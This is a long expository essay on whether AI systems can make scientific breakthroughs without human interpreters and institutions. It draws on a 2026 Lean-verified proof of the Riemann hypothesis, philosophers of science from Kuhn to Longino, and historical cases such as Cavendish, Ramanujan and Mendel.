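# Whether AI Alone Can Produce Scientific Breakthroughs Without Institutions and Interpreters

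## What it would mean for AI to make a breakthrough alone

AI systems now produce original results in science and mathematics, some with very little human help. Whether such a system could make a scientific breakthrough alone depends on both what the system can do and what counts as a breakthrough. Many historians, philosophers and sociologists of science hold that a result becomes a breakthrough only once other people have checked it, explained it, applied it and built on it. If they are right, a system that produces results by itself has done part of the work, and journals, laboratories, teachers and users, or something that can stand in for them, must do the rest.

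A scientific result can exist for a long time before anyone sees its importance. In 1866 Gregor Mendel published a readable paper on pea experiments that contained the basic rules of heredity, but biologists paid it almost no attention until 1900. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and it consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. By the next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library had checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that it was correct. Unlike Mendel's paper, the proof had its whole profession's attention, but there was no readable version and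 almost nobody understood it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true."

### Findings and breakthroughs

A *finding* is a new result, such as a proof, a measurement, a compound or a law, whether or not anyone has taken it up. A *breakthrough* is a finding that changes what others in a field can know or do. By these definitions, Mendel's 1866 finding became a breakthrough about 34 years later.

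To be a breakthrough, a finding must be important as well as correct. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on whether AI models can discover anything, points out that anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining together a few known facts. Results that matter are hard to find, and what researchers regard as important depends partly on taste and fashion. The commentary also expressed doubt that AI would soon indisputably demonstrate useful new ideas, a forecast that the proofs of 2026 have made out of date. Its concern about taste still holds, and is a reason to define a breakthrough by what others can know or do afterwards rather than by how much they admire it.

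Several kinds of people and institutions help turn a finding into a breakthrough. An *interpreter* is a person or system that works out what a finding means and explains it to others. In mathematics, much of this work used to be done in the course of proving a theorem, because a person who could prove it usually understood it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes proofs as a proxy for human understanding that loses its value once machines can produce proofs without that understanding. Sanderson wants good explanations to earn the kind of academic credit that new proofs have earned.

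A *community of application* consists of the people who turn a finding into methods, treatments, products or further theory. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has an unusually large one, with more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries, according to Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026). Manyika is a senior executive at Google, but the scale of AlphaFold's use is not in dispute. *Follow-up research* is later work that tests, extends or uses a finding. An *institution* is a lasting arrangement that organises research, such as a journal, university, funder, database, regulator or prize.

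The words "know or do" in the definition of a breakthrough allow a result to count even if people use it without understanding it, and some writers would object. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts how strongly a protein will bind to another molecule but doesn't show which interactions cause the binding. The paper calls this a technical achievement and not necessarily a scientific discovery. But if chemists used the model to design better drugs, it would have changed what they could do.

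### Models, agents and Lean

A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it on people's judgements of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it can answer questions, write code and work through a long argument. Claude is a language model. AlphaFold is a more specialised program that learned from data about proteins and does one kind of task. People call both AI, which is why Manyika repeats the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's description of the term as a "suitcase word".

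An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, search or laboratory instruments. It might read twenty papers, write a program to test an idea from one of them, and revise the program based on its output. An *autonomous research system* is one or more agents that people have set up to go from a question to a written result with little or no human input.

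In a *formal proof*, every step is explicit enough for a computer program to check. Proofs in journals skip steps that an expert can fill in, and referees decide whether to believe them. In Lean, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, remarks in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. This matters a good deal when the author is a language model, which can write a plausible argument with a missing or faulty step. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have written for one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that each addition makes the next formal proof easier.

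The kernel has no way to tell whether a theorem is the one that people had in mind. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put four questions to the Riemann proof:

- Does the formal statement in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile, that is, does the computer process all of it without errors?
- Is the theorem that the code proves exactly that statement, and not an easier one with the same name?
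- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean itself?

Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools compared the statements, and several checking programs by different programmers checked the proof. Only the question about meaning required mathematical judgement, and experts had already dealt with it when they vetted the statement in Mathlib. So even a computer-checked proof depends on a shared library and on people who know what its definitions are supposed to mean. A reader can't learn how the proof works from any of the four answers.

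By December 2026 the strongest models had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents were doing a growing share of the research done on computers. They usually worked under supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, which reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and worked with full autonomy in none of the parts the company had measured.

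### Three senses of "alone"

The claim that an AI system did something alone may be about what it started from, who steered it, or who took over when it had finished. A result from May 2026 shows that work can be done alone in one of these senses but not in another. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

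**Before the finding.** Erdős, not the model, posed the problem, and the model learned from text that included eighty years of other people's mathematics. AlphaFold's question also came from people. Manyika traces it to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who proposed in his 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein's amino acid sequence fully determines its shape. AlphaFold's data came from laboratories that had worked out protein structures by experiment.

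An AI system could inherit much less than this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a range from a system with access to all existing mathematics, which must go beyond it to discover anything, to an imaginary "MathZero", which gets only the foundations and has to rediscover the rest. A researcher could also train a model on the mathematics known up to some date and compare its discoveries with what people found later. The paper notes that a system allowed to choose its own questions may build up a separate "AI mathematics" that people already know or find uninteresting.

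No human scientist has worked alone in this sense either, so it would be odd to make it a test of AI's originality. It is more useful to examine the knowledge that AI does not inherit. A model that learns from text will not acquire practitioners' *tacit knowledge*, the skill and know-how that they have not written down or cannot. Studies of laboratory work and of robot laboratories are relevant to this gap.

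**During the finding**, the issue is how much people steer the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale whose upper levels run from a collaborator that coordinates with a person as an equal, through an expert that drives the work with a person's guidance, to full autonomy. Most agents fall short of the top level. The proofs of 2026 differ widely in how much people steered the AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's point that Alpöge guided Claude for months, with an expert's knowledge of the field, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Even with a single prompt, a person chooses the problem. The evidence on steering comes from the history of each proof, tests of autonomous research systems, records of how scientists use AI, and surveys.

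After a result is found, somebody has to check it, explain it, apply it and extend it. Mathematicians outside OpenAI did so quickly with the Erdős problem. A group that included Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked and simplified the proof and put it in context, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), and Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The model found the counterexample nearly alone, but many people contributed before and after that step.

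In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs from most to least "digested". The first had a human-readable text, the second had a readable text that still needed proper writing up, and the third, the Riemann proof, existed only in Lean. In a post about the equations of fluid flow that September, Tao (2026) had also warned that an AI solution might answer a famous question in a way that spoils it as a source of further advances. On that view, a finding can harm a field if nobody learns from it.

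Most of the evidence from before AI concerns this last stage. It includes case histories of neglected findings, citation statistics, and natural experiments, in which an outside event changes research conditions for one group of scientists but not another. Further evidence comes from the aftermath of the 2026 proofs and from economists' models of where research slows down when one part of it speeds up.

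### What a community is needed for

People who say that science needs a community may be making either of two claims. The *constitutive claim* is that nothing counts as a discovery until a community accepts it as one. The *causal claim* is that findings are rarely made, corrected or made useful without a community, whether or not we call them discoveries.

The essay *Science as Collective Sensemaking* holds that an AI model's discoveries become science only when they enter scientists' collective understanding, and asks whether Mendel's discovery mattered while no one knew of it. This is the constitutive claim, or close to it. The essay also makes a causal claim when it suggests that the speed at which scientists can absorb new findings may limit the gains from AI. If AI doubled the number of good findings and new treatments doubled soon afterwards, the causal claim would be wrong, but the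 constitutive claim could still be right.

Arguments over the speed of progress depend only on the causal claim, not on what "discovery" means. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* accepts that the technical achievement is real but replies that faster discovery depends on institutions as well as intelligence.

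Neither claim settles whether the members of the community must be human. For most of the history of science there were no other candidates, so writers had little reason to ask. An article in Social Science Space (2026) argues that science can be a source of authoritative knowledge only because it rests on human life, with its shared goals and experiences. The work that followed the Riemann proof makes the answer less clear. 王 (2026) reported in *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* that hundreds of people helped check and shorten the code, but AI did most of the cutting. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes the guide as unfinished, with thirteen of the hypotheses it relies on still unproved. AI was already doing part of the interpreter's job, though people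 had decided that the job was worth doing and were the intended readers.

Imagine a number theorist who reads the certificate for the Riemann proof. She might reject the constitutive claim because she thinks the hypothesis was proved as soon as a valid proof existed, whether or not anyone could follow it. She might still accept the causal claim, because she expects number theory to gain little until somebody extracts the proof's ideas in a usable form. She might also think AI agents could extract and use those ideas as well as her colleagues could, and so see no need for the community to be human.

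In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede disagree with her on the first and last points. They hold that a proof must be something people can share and follow, and that it must give humans understanding. They could accept every prediction she makes about the future of number theory and still deny that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Their position leaves open whether a machine can discover something. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that a discoverer does not need the mental capacities that AI systems are supposed to lack, such as awareness of one's own reasoning.

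## Philosophical arguments that a discovery needs a community

Duede and Friedman were responding to philosophers who locate discovery in the mind of the discoverer. Other writers locate it in exchanges between people, and most of their arguments date from the 1930s to the 1990s. Some of these arguments, if they succeed, support the constitutive claim, while others support only the causal one.

### Kuhn and the discovery of oxygen

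The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known argument in 1962, in an article for the journal *Science* and in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He asked who discovered oxygen, and when. Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, prepared the first fairly pure sample but published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury. He took it for nitrous oxide in 1774, then decided in 1775 that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, phlogiston being a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, working in Paris and possibly acting on a hint from Priestley, reported in 1775 that the gas was a purer form of air. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas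 and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

Kuhn's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To discover a new sort of thing, someone must recognise both *that* it exists and *what* it is.
2. When existing theory has not prepared scientists for the thing, these two recognitions come at different times, and often to different people.
3. So a discovery of this sort is an extended process, with no exact date and often no single author.

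Priestley produced the gas but was wrong about what it was. Lavoisier was partly wrong too, since he thought oxygen gas was a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, and by then oxygen had long been a standard chemical. Kuhn concluded only that oxygen had not been discovered before 1774 and had been by 1777 or shortly afterwards.

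These premises don't require a community, because one person could recognise both things, as Kuhn's own example of X-rays shows. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing when it should not have been. He investigated for seven weeks, rarely leaving the laboratory, and worked out a good deal about the new radiation before he announced it. At least one other researcher had seen the same glow and discovered nothing. Kuhn dates the discovery to between 8 November and 28 December and places all of it in Würzburg.

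Kuhn's argument involves a community only through a further premise, that a discovery is complete when scientists have adjusted their theory so that they expect the anomaly. If "their theory" means the one a whole field shares, Kuhn was claiming that a community is part of what makes something a discovery. But then his dates for X-rays are too early, because Lord Kelvin first responded to the announcement by calling them an elaborate hoax. If it means the investigator's own theory, Röntgen could have completed the discovery alone. The text supports both readings, but the second fits Kuhn's examples better.

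Kuhn also left it unclear how accurately a discoverer must understand what the thing is. In *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, Schindler discusses the philosopher Robert Hudson's view that a description good enough to pick the thing out is sufficient. Priestley could pick out his gas, so on Hudson's account he discovered oxygen. Schindler objects that this makes discovery too easy. Physicists could pick out cathode rays by the green glow they caused decades before J. J. Thomson's experiments of 1897, but nobody says they discovered the electron. He would require a discoverer to identify some of the thing's essential properties, enough to distinguish it from everything else known at the time. On this view, what others know affects how much a discoverer has to get right, but they don't have to agree with the discoverer.

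Scientists sometimes know what they are looking for before they find it. Theorists described the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detected it almost fifty years later. Schindler points out that Kuhn thought such discoveries could happen in an instant, because the field already knew what to look for. Proving a famous conjecture is more like detecting the Higgs boson than like discovering oxygen. Mathematicians knew what the Riemann hypothesis stated for 167 years before anyone knew that it was true. Kuhn's argument therefore gives little reason to deny that an AI system which proves such a conjecture has discovered something. It applies better to a result that nobody was looking for, where someone still has to work out what the system has found.

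### Fleck and Brannigan on facts and status

In the 1930s, Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, had made the bolder claim that facts are products of collectives. According to Sady (2025), in *Ludwik Fleck*, he started from the premise that cognition is collective because it is possible only with knowledge acquired from other people. When people exchange ideas they form a *thought collective*, which develops a *thought style*, a shared readiness to notice some things and overlook others. Fleck reasoned that what a researcher can establish as a fact depends on a thought style, and that thought styles belong to collectives. The historian Steven Shapin summarised the position Fleck took in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* as the view that facts are "invented, not discovered".

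Fleck's main example was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. The first trials, in 1906, identified only a minority of known cases, and the theory behind them was mistaken. Over the following years, many laboratories adjusted the reagents and learned how to read the results, until doctors had a test they could use. The participants later remembered this as a fairly direct route to a goal they had always held.

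This is good evidence for the causal claim, because the first team's test became useful only after other people had worked on it. But it doesn't establish the constitutive claim. Even if nobody could have established a fact without a collective, it doesn't follow that the collective made it a fact. The patients had syphilis whether or not the laboratories had their reagents right. AI also easily satisfies Fleck's first premise, since a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge from people's writing. Fleck wrote about collectives of people, but his argument requires only members who learn from one another and come to share a way of seeing.

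The sociologist Augustine Brannigan came closest to stating the constitutive claim outright. His book *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981) belongs to a brief period after Kuhn's book when sociologists took an interest in discovery, which Lynch and Coulter describe in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*. Brannigan asked how people come to call something a discovery, rather than what happens in a discoverer's head. He argued that they do so when an announcement seems to them relevant to a scientific problem, the outcome of real research, true, and new. Discovery is therefore a status that a community confers on a result by judging it in this way.

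Brannigan applied this view to Mendel. Readers in 1866 took the pea paper as a contribution to the study of plant hybrids, which is how Mendel had presented it. It became the founding discovery of genetics in 1900, when botanists with similar results were disputing priority. Schaffer gives historical support for treating discovery as a status. In *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy*, he argues that stories about heroic moments of discovery took shape along with the organised scientific disciplines, and he quotes Goethe's remark that "every discovery is property".

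Brannigan's theory is convincing as an account of how scientists award credit, but less so as an account of what a discovery is. The community confers the status of discovery because it thinks the result is true and new, and it can be wrong about both. If a discovery were nothing more than that status, a community could never be mistaken in withholding it. Brannigan could reply that anyone who says the biologists of 1866 missed a discovery is conferring the status again, on behalf of a later community. That is consistent, but it limits the theory to the history of credit. The theory could then explain who gets called the discoverer of an AI-generated drug, but not whether the drug works.

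### The realist objection

A realist here is someone who thinks facts about nature and mathematics don't depend on what scientists believe. On this view, a molecule that kills a bacterium will kill it even if every pharmacologist rejects the idea, and a theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has read the proof. Duede and Friedman cite Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who found in the 1840s that hand-washing reduced deaths from fever in a maternity ward. His colleagues rejected the finding and ostracised him, and he died in an asylum. It would be strange to say that he had discovered nothing until the profession accepted his finding.

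Duede and Friedman also imagine a case without a scientist. A future version of AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein that human methods could not have mapped, and a company's automated process uses the prediction to design a successful hair-loss drug. Nobody understands how the protein folds. They think it would be stilted to say that the company had found and exploited the structure but it remained undiscovered.

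A defender of the constitutive claim can answer that the realist has confused a fact with its discovery. People breathed oxygen long before anyone discovered it in 1774. In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an hit pieces of the Terracotta Army, the buried clay soldiers of China's first emperor, and most people credit them with a find rather than an archaeological discovery. So a discovery must consist of more than the fact itself.

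That is right, but the defender still has to show that what the farmers lacked was other people's acceptance. Semmelweis had compared death rates, tried a remedy and seen it work, so he had supplied whatever the farmers lacked without his colleagues' agreement. His case therefore counts against the constitutive claim.

The realist's objection does not refute the causal claim that a discovery needs a community to have practical effects. Semmelweis's finding saved few lives while other doctors refused to wash their hands. The molecule in the realist's example kills bacteria whatever anyone believes, but it cures patients only if somebody makes it, establishes a safe dose and persuades doctors to prescribe it.

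### Polanyi, Hardwig and Longino on working with others

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists achieve more when they can see one another's results. He compared research to a large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes away a share of the pieces, hardly any will fit together, but if they all work on the puzzle in sight of one another, each piece placed shows the others what they might do next. Polanyi reasoned that no single authority knows enough to direct all of science, and that each scientist can choose a good next problem by looking at what others have just published. He concluded that independent scientists who keep adjusting to one another's results will outdo both isolated workers and a central planner.

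This supports only the causal claim, since a lone helper can still place a piece correctly. It also gives little reason to think the helpers must be human, because they need only see the puzzle, recognise an opening and show their work. An AI system would resemble the helper who took a share of the pieces away only if it kept its results to itself instead of publishing them in usable form. But Polanyi also thought that good judgement in choosing problems passes from master to apprentice as tacit knowledge, which might be harder for AI to acquire.

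John Hardwig's argument is about knowing a result more than finding it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, credits him with starting the current philosophical discussion of trust in science. In 1985, Hardwig used the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. He reasoned that when no individual has the full evidence for a result, either only the group knows it, or individuals know it by trusting their colleagues for the evidence they lack. In both cases, the trustworthiness of other people is, in his words, "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

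If only the group can know the result, then a group is part of what knowing it consists in, which is a constitutive claim about knowledge. The conclusion is weaker if individuals can know the result through trust. The argument also covers only results that are too large for one investigator to justify, and Röntgen's was not. Even a large result need not depend on trust in its author, since a computer can check a proof as long as the Riemann one.

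The philosopher Helen Longino gave the most detailed account of what a community has to do. Her argument, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), begins with the premise that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. A researcher can't be aware of all of her own assumptions, but someone who doesn't share them may notice them. Longino concluded that objectivity belongs to communities that criticise one another's work effectively. In the version she gave in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), such a community meets four conditions:

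- **Venues.** There are recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and criticism gets space alongside original research.
- **Uptake.** Members change their beliefs in response to criticism and don't merely tolerate it.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and defenders can appeal to some of the same public standards, so that a criticism bears on the aims of the community.
- **Tempered equality of authority.** Members take criticism seriously whoever makes it, while allowing for differences in expertise. Rank and power do not settle disputes.

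Longino's conditions help to tell when a consensus amounts to shared knowledge, a question that *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* also takes up. The doctors who dismissed Semmelweis largely agreed with one another, but they failed the condition of uptake, so on her account their agreement carried little weight. Longino claims that acceptance by the right kind of community is part of what makes something scientific knowledge. Her premises don't show that discovery also requires such acceptance. A lone researcher with hidden assumptions may still be right, although she is more likely to be wrong and less likely to find out.

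AI systems could in principle meet all four conditions, because they can publish criticisms, revise their conclusions and apply public standards. The difficulty is the premise about assumptions, because copies of one model might criticise each other and still share every blind spot. Human scientists with the same training have this problem too, so Longino's argument requires members with different assumptions but leaves open whether any of them must be people.

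Shared standards can also keep scientists from recognizing a discovery, as happened with oxygen. Chemists shared a routine test for the "goodness" of air, in which they mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and they expected any other gas to leave more. Kuhn reports that Priestley and Lavoisier both ran the test on oxygen, got a residue close to one volume, and concluded that they had air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and partly by accident. With four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained.

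### Whether the members must be human

Duede and Friedman define a discovery as success in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Jocelyn Bell Burnell revealed a gap in 1967, when she was a second-year doctoral student. She noticed an odd recurring signal in a radio telescope's output and pursued it. She had found the first pulsar, though others had to explain its significance to her. The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil between fish and four-legged animals, bridged a gap that biologists already knew about.

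Duede and Friedman's AI example is bin packing, which means fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible, in this case when each item must be placed before the next one arrives. Researchers had a language model write scoring rules, tested each rule automatically, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve, over about a million rounds. This produced a new rule that packed items tightly but avoided leaving small, useless spaces. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with the discovery because, they argue, its human designers could not have made it alone, but they do not call the system a scientist or propose it for prizes.

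They consider the objection that a discoverer needs social standing, such as being trusted by colleagues or being able to give reasons when asked. They grant that most current systems lack this standing but regard that as a historical accident that will become harder to defend as AI contributes more. Their account thus allows AI discoverers and does not require anyone to accept the result. It still depends on a community in one respect, because the gap that a discoverer bridges is a gap in what some field knows. A field made up partly or wholly of AI systems could also have such gaps.

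Duede and Friedman mention the possibility that the discoverer is always a collective, a position the philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi defended in 2022. Clark and Khosrowi argued that most discoveries have many contributors, and that credit should depend on how relevant, replaceable, laborious, direct, original and independent each contribution was. They imagined Eric, a research assistant who knows no biochemistry but can calculate protein structures faster and more accurately than his colleagues. They argued that if Eric deserves some credit, AlphaFold does too, because it does the same job. They rated AlphaFold highly on everything except leadership and independence, since it did not choose its own questions.

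This argument explicitly allows AI members. But Clark and Khosrowi's collective consists of those who help make a discovery, and they don't show that a wider community must accept it afterwards. Their low rating of AI's independence is also dated. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that the human role in some research can now be reduced largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) examines efforts to have AI help set the research agenda.

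Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, comes nearest to saying that only humans can belong to the scientific community. Buccella argues that AI models learn about the world only from data that people have selected and prepared, so AlphaFold makes existing information easier to analyse but provides no new knowledge on its own. The essay also argues that scientists create knowledge through skilled practice, debate and agreed standards, which grow out of human values and ways of living. Buccella therefore concludes that science without people would become a caricature of itself.

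The first argument would apply equally to students, who also learn from material that other people have prepared and yet go on to make discoveries. AlphaFold's training data did not contain the structures that it later predicted, and the proofs of 2026 were not in any archive. The second argument describes human science accurately but assumes that the human part is essential. Buccella shows that science needs practice, debate and standards, but gives no separate reason why AI systems could not take part in them. Krenn and Champion (2026) instead propose translating aims such as curiosity, surprise and understanding into objectives that a computer can pursue and that don't presuppose a human mind. It is unclear how far this can be done, but the proposal shows that the question is open.

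Koskinen has the strongest case for keeping AI out, at least for now. Her argument has three premises:

1. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they must trust them, and trust is appropriate only towards someone who can be held responsible.
2. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible, so scientists can rely on it, as they rely on a thermometer, but cannot trust it.
3. With an ordinary instrument, scientists can trust the people who built and understand it. Many AI systems are too complex for anyone to understand fully, including their developers.

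A scientist who uses such a system therefore depends on something that nobody can fully answer for. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that made image-recognition programs report a toaster, almost whatever else was in the picture. Testing can expose faults like this one and show that a program is usually reliable, but in her view reliability does not replace responsibility. She is also not satisfied with treating the scientist and the program as a single agent, because the scientist would be answering for the program's processes without being able to inspect them.

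This argument does exclude current AI systems from full membership, because it depends on something they lack rather than assuming that members must be human. The third premise is the weak one. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that full transparency may be too much to ask of AI, since human science also involves uncertainty. People can't fully inspect their own reasoning either. Their colleagues trust them because they follow shared rules for testing and reporting, and a scientist who uses AI can follow those rules too.

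The objection matters less when a result can be justified separately from the process that produced it. Koskinen agrees that an opaque system does no harm when it only suggests an idea that people then justify by other means. A Lean proof fits that description because people can check it without understanding how the model found it, and the programmers who wrote Lean's kernel can answer for what it does. A protein structure that AlphaFold has predicted but no laboratory has measured lacks that independent support.

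## Case histories of findings that waited for interpreters and users

Historians have closely studied several findings that others were slow to take up, and these cases bear mainly on the causal claim. Some had no readers. Others had readers who couldn't understand them, or who believed them but lacked the means to use them.

### Cavendish's unpublished experiments

Henry Cavendish, an English aristocrat and scientist, published two papers on electricity in the 1770s. When he died in 1810, he left twenty packets of further electrical research that nobody had seen. They included an experiment from 1772–73 on how the force between electric charges weakens with distance. Joseph Priestley had suggested in 1767 that the electric force follows an inverse-square law, as gravity does, so that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

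Cavendish tested the inverse-square law of electric force by enclosing a conducting globe in a hollow conducting sphere, joining the two with a wire, and electrifying them. He then removed the wire, opened the sphere and tested the globe. The law implies that the globe should have no charge. A narrow cone extended in both directions from any point inside a charged sphere cuts off two patches of its surface. The area of each patch, and therefore its charge, is proportional to *r*², where *r* is its distance from the point. Under an inverse-square law, each unit of charge exerts a force proportional to 1/*r*², so the distances cancel and the two patches push equally hard in opposite directions. Under any other power of the distance, the forces would not balance, and charge would move along the wire to or from the globe. Cavendish found no charge on the globe, and calculated that he would have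 detected some if the exponent had differed from 2 by more than about 1/50.

The law is now named after Charles-Augustin Coulomb, who published measurements of the force in 1785. Falconer (2026), in *History, mathematics and physics*, notes that Coulomb reported only three data points, all close together. Cavendish had also found that a conductor can store more charge with glass or another solid insulator than with air. Michael Faraday later discovered this independently.

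The physicist James Clerk Maxwell obtained the packets in 1874 and published them in October 1879, a month before his death. He and his student Donald McAlister repeated the experiment with better equipment and reduced the possible error in the exponent to 1/21,600. Maxwell's account of what it proved had a gap, because they had tested only one size of sphere. To rule out every other law, and not only other powers of the distance, he needed the result to hold for spheres of every size.

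Falconer (2015) reports in *Editing Cavendish* that Maxwell printed the laboratory journals at length to establish that Cavendish "made these discoveries a century ago". If the constitutive claim is true, Cavendish discovered nothing in 1773, and on Brannigan's view the physicists of 1879 gave his findings the status of discoveries. But those physicists dated the discovery to the 1770s, as people would if they thought acceptance recognised a discovery rather than created it.

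Cavendish's case fits the causal claim better. Maxwell believed that electrical measurement would have developed much earlier if Cavendish had published. British physicists were still arguing about the inverse-square law in the 1860s, partly because William Snow Harris, an eminent experimenter, denied that it held generally.

But Harris had the packets by 1849. He described the experiment in his last book and still did not change his mind. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, saw the papers briefly that year and noticed that Cavendish had measured the capacity of a disc as 1/1.57 of that of a sphere with the same radius. The new mathematical theory gave 1/1.571. Thomson recognized the papers' value because he knew the theory, although Harris had better access to them. Thomson spent the next twenty years urging people to publish them.

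### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a 25-year-old clerk in Madras without a degree, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913 and enclosed about 120 results, almost all without proofs. He had taught himself largely from a compendium that listed thousands of theorems and proved few of them. He had published in an Indian journal and had supporters in Madras, but none of these supporters could judge his most original work. Two other English mathematicians had not given him any useful help.

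Hardy went through Ramanujan's letter with his colleague J. E. Littlewood. Some of the results were already known, and Hardy could prove others with effort. A few were unlike anything he had seen, and he decided they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers turned out to be false.

Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914. Four years later he and Hardy published a formula for the number of partitions of *n*, the ways of writing *n* as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 4 has five partitions. For large *n* the count is close to e^(π√(2*n*/3)) / (4*n*√3). The method they developed to prove this is still a standard tool in number theory.

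Hardy therefore did several jobs that Ramanujan could not easily have done for himself. He sorted true statements from false ones, taught Ramanujan what other mathematicians would accept as a proof, and connected the results to existing theory. Mathematicians finished proving the results in Ramanujan's early notebooks only in the 1990s, long after both men had died, and in 2002 Sander Zwegers explained how the "mock theta functions" in Ramanujan's last letter fit into the rest of mathematics.

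Hardy first had to decide whether to believe the results in Ramanujan's letter. Lean had already checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its readers only had to find the ideas in it.

### Mendel and his rediscoverers

Mendel had an audience for his work on peas. He lectured on it in Brno in February and March 1865, published it the next year, and corresponded with the prominent Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli. He had raised some 10,000 plants and followed seven traits, such as whether seeds were round or wrinkled, from one generation to the next. When he crossed two pure varieties and let the hybrids fertilise themselves, one form of each trait outnumbered the other by about three to one among their offspring.

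Other people had similar numbers but did not recognize their significance. Olby (1997), in *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics*, describes a snapdragon cross in which Charles Darwin counted 88 plants of one form, 37 of the other and two in between. Darwin attributed the result to competing "tendencies" of varying strength. In 1899 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries counted 3,167 yellow and 1,092 white seeds in hybrid maize, a ratio of 2.9 to 1, and remarked only that such hybrids could reproduce both parental types. He announced Mendel's rule a year later, but in 1899 he had no reason to look for a simple ratio in his data.

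The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent argued in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972) that Mendel's separate hereditary units matched nothing in the anatomy or physiology of the 1860s. In Stent's account, biologists had reason to take Mendel's work seriously by 1900, because microscopists had found chromosomes and watched them divide, and statistics had become common in biology.

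The three botanists who announced the rediscovery disagreed about what Mendel had discovered. *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* (Müller-Wille, 2018) compares their papers. De Vries wrote in March 1900 that Mendel had shown two laws for the special case of peas, and that his own work had established them generally. In April Carl Correns replied that Mendel had stated only one law, and that the other, under which a hybrid shows only one of the two parental forms, was not Mendel's. In 1901 Erich von Tschermak credited Mendel only with finding that traits differ in how strongly organisms pass them on and express them. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded in 1936 that each generation had "found in Mendel's paper only what it expected to find".

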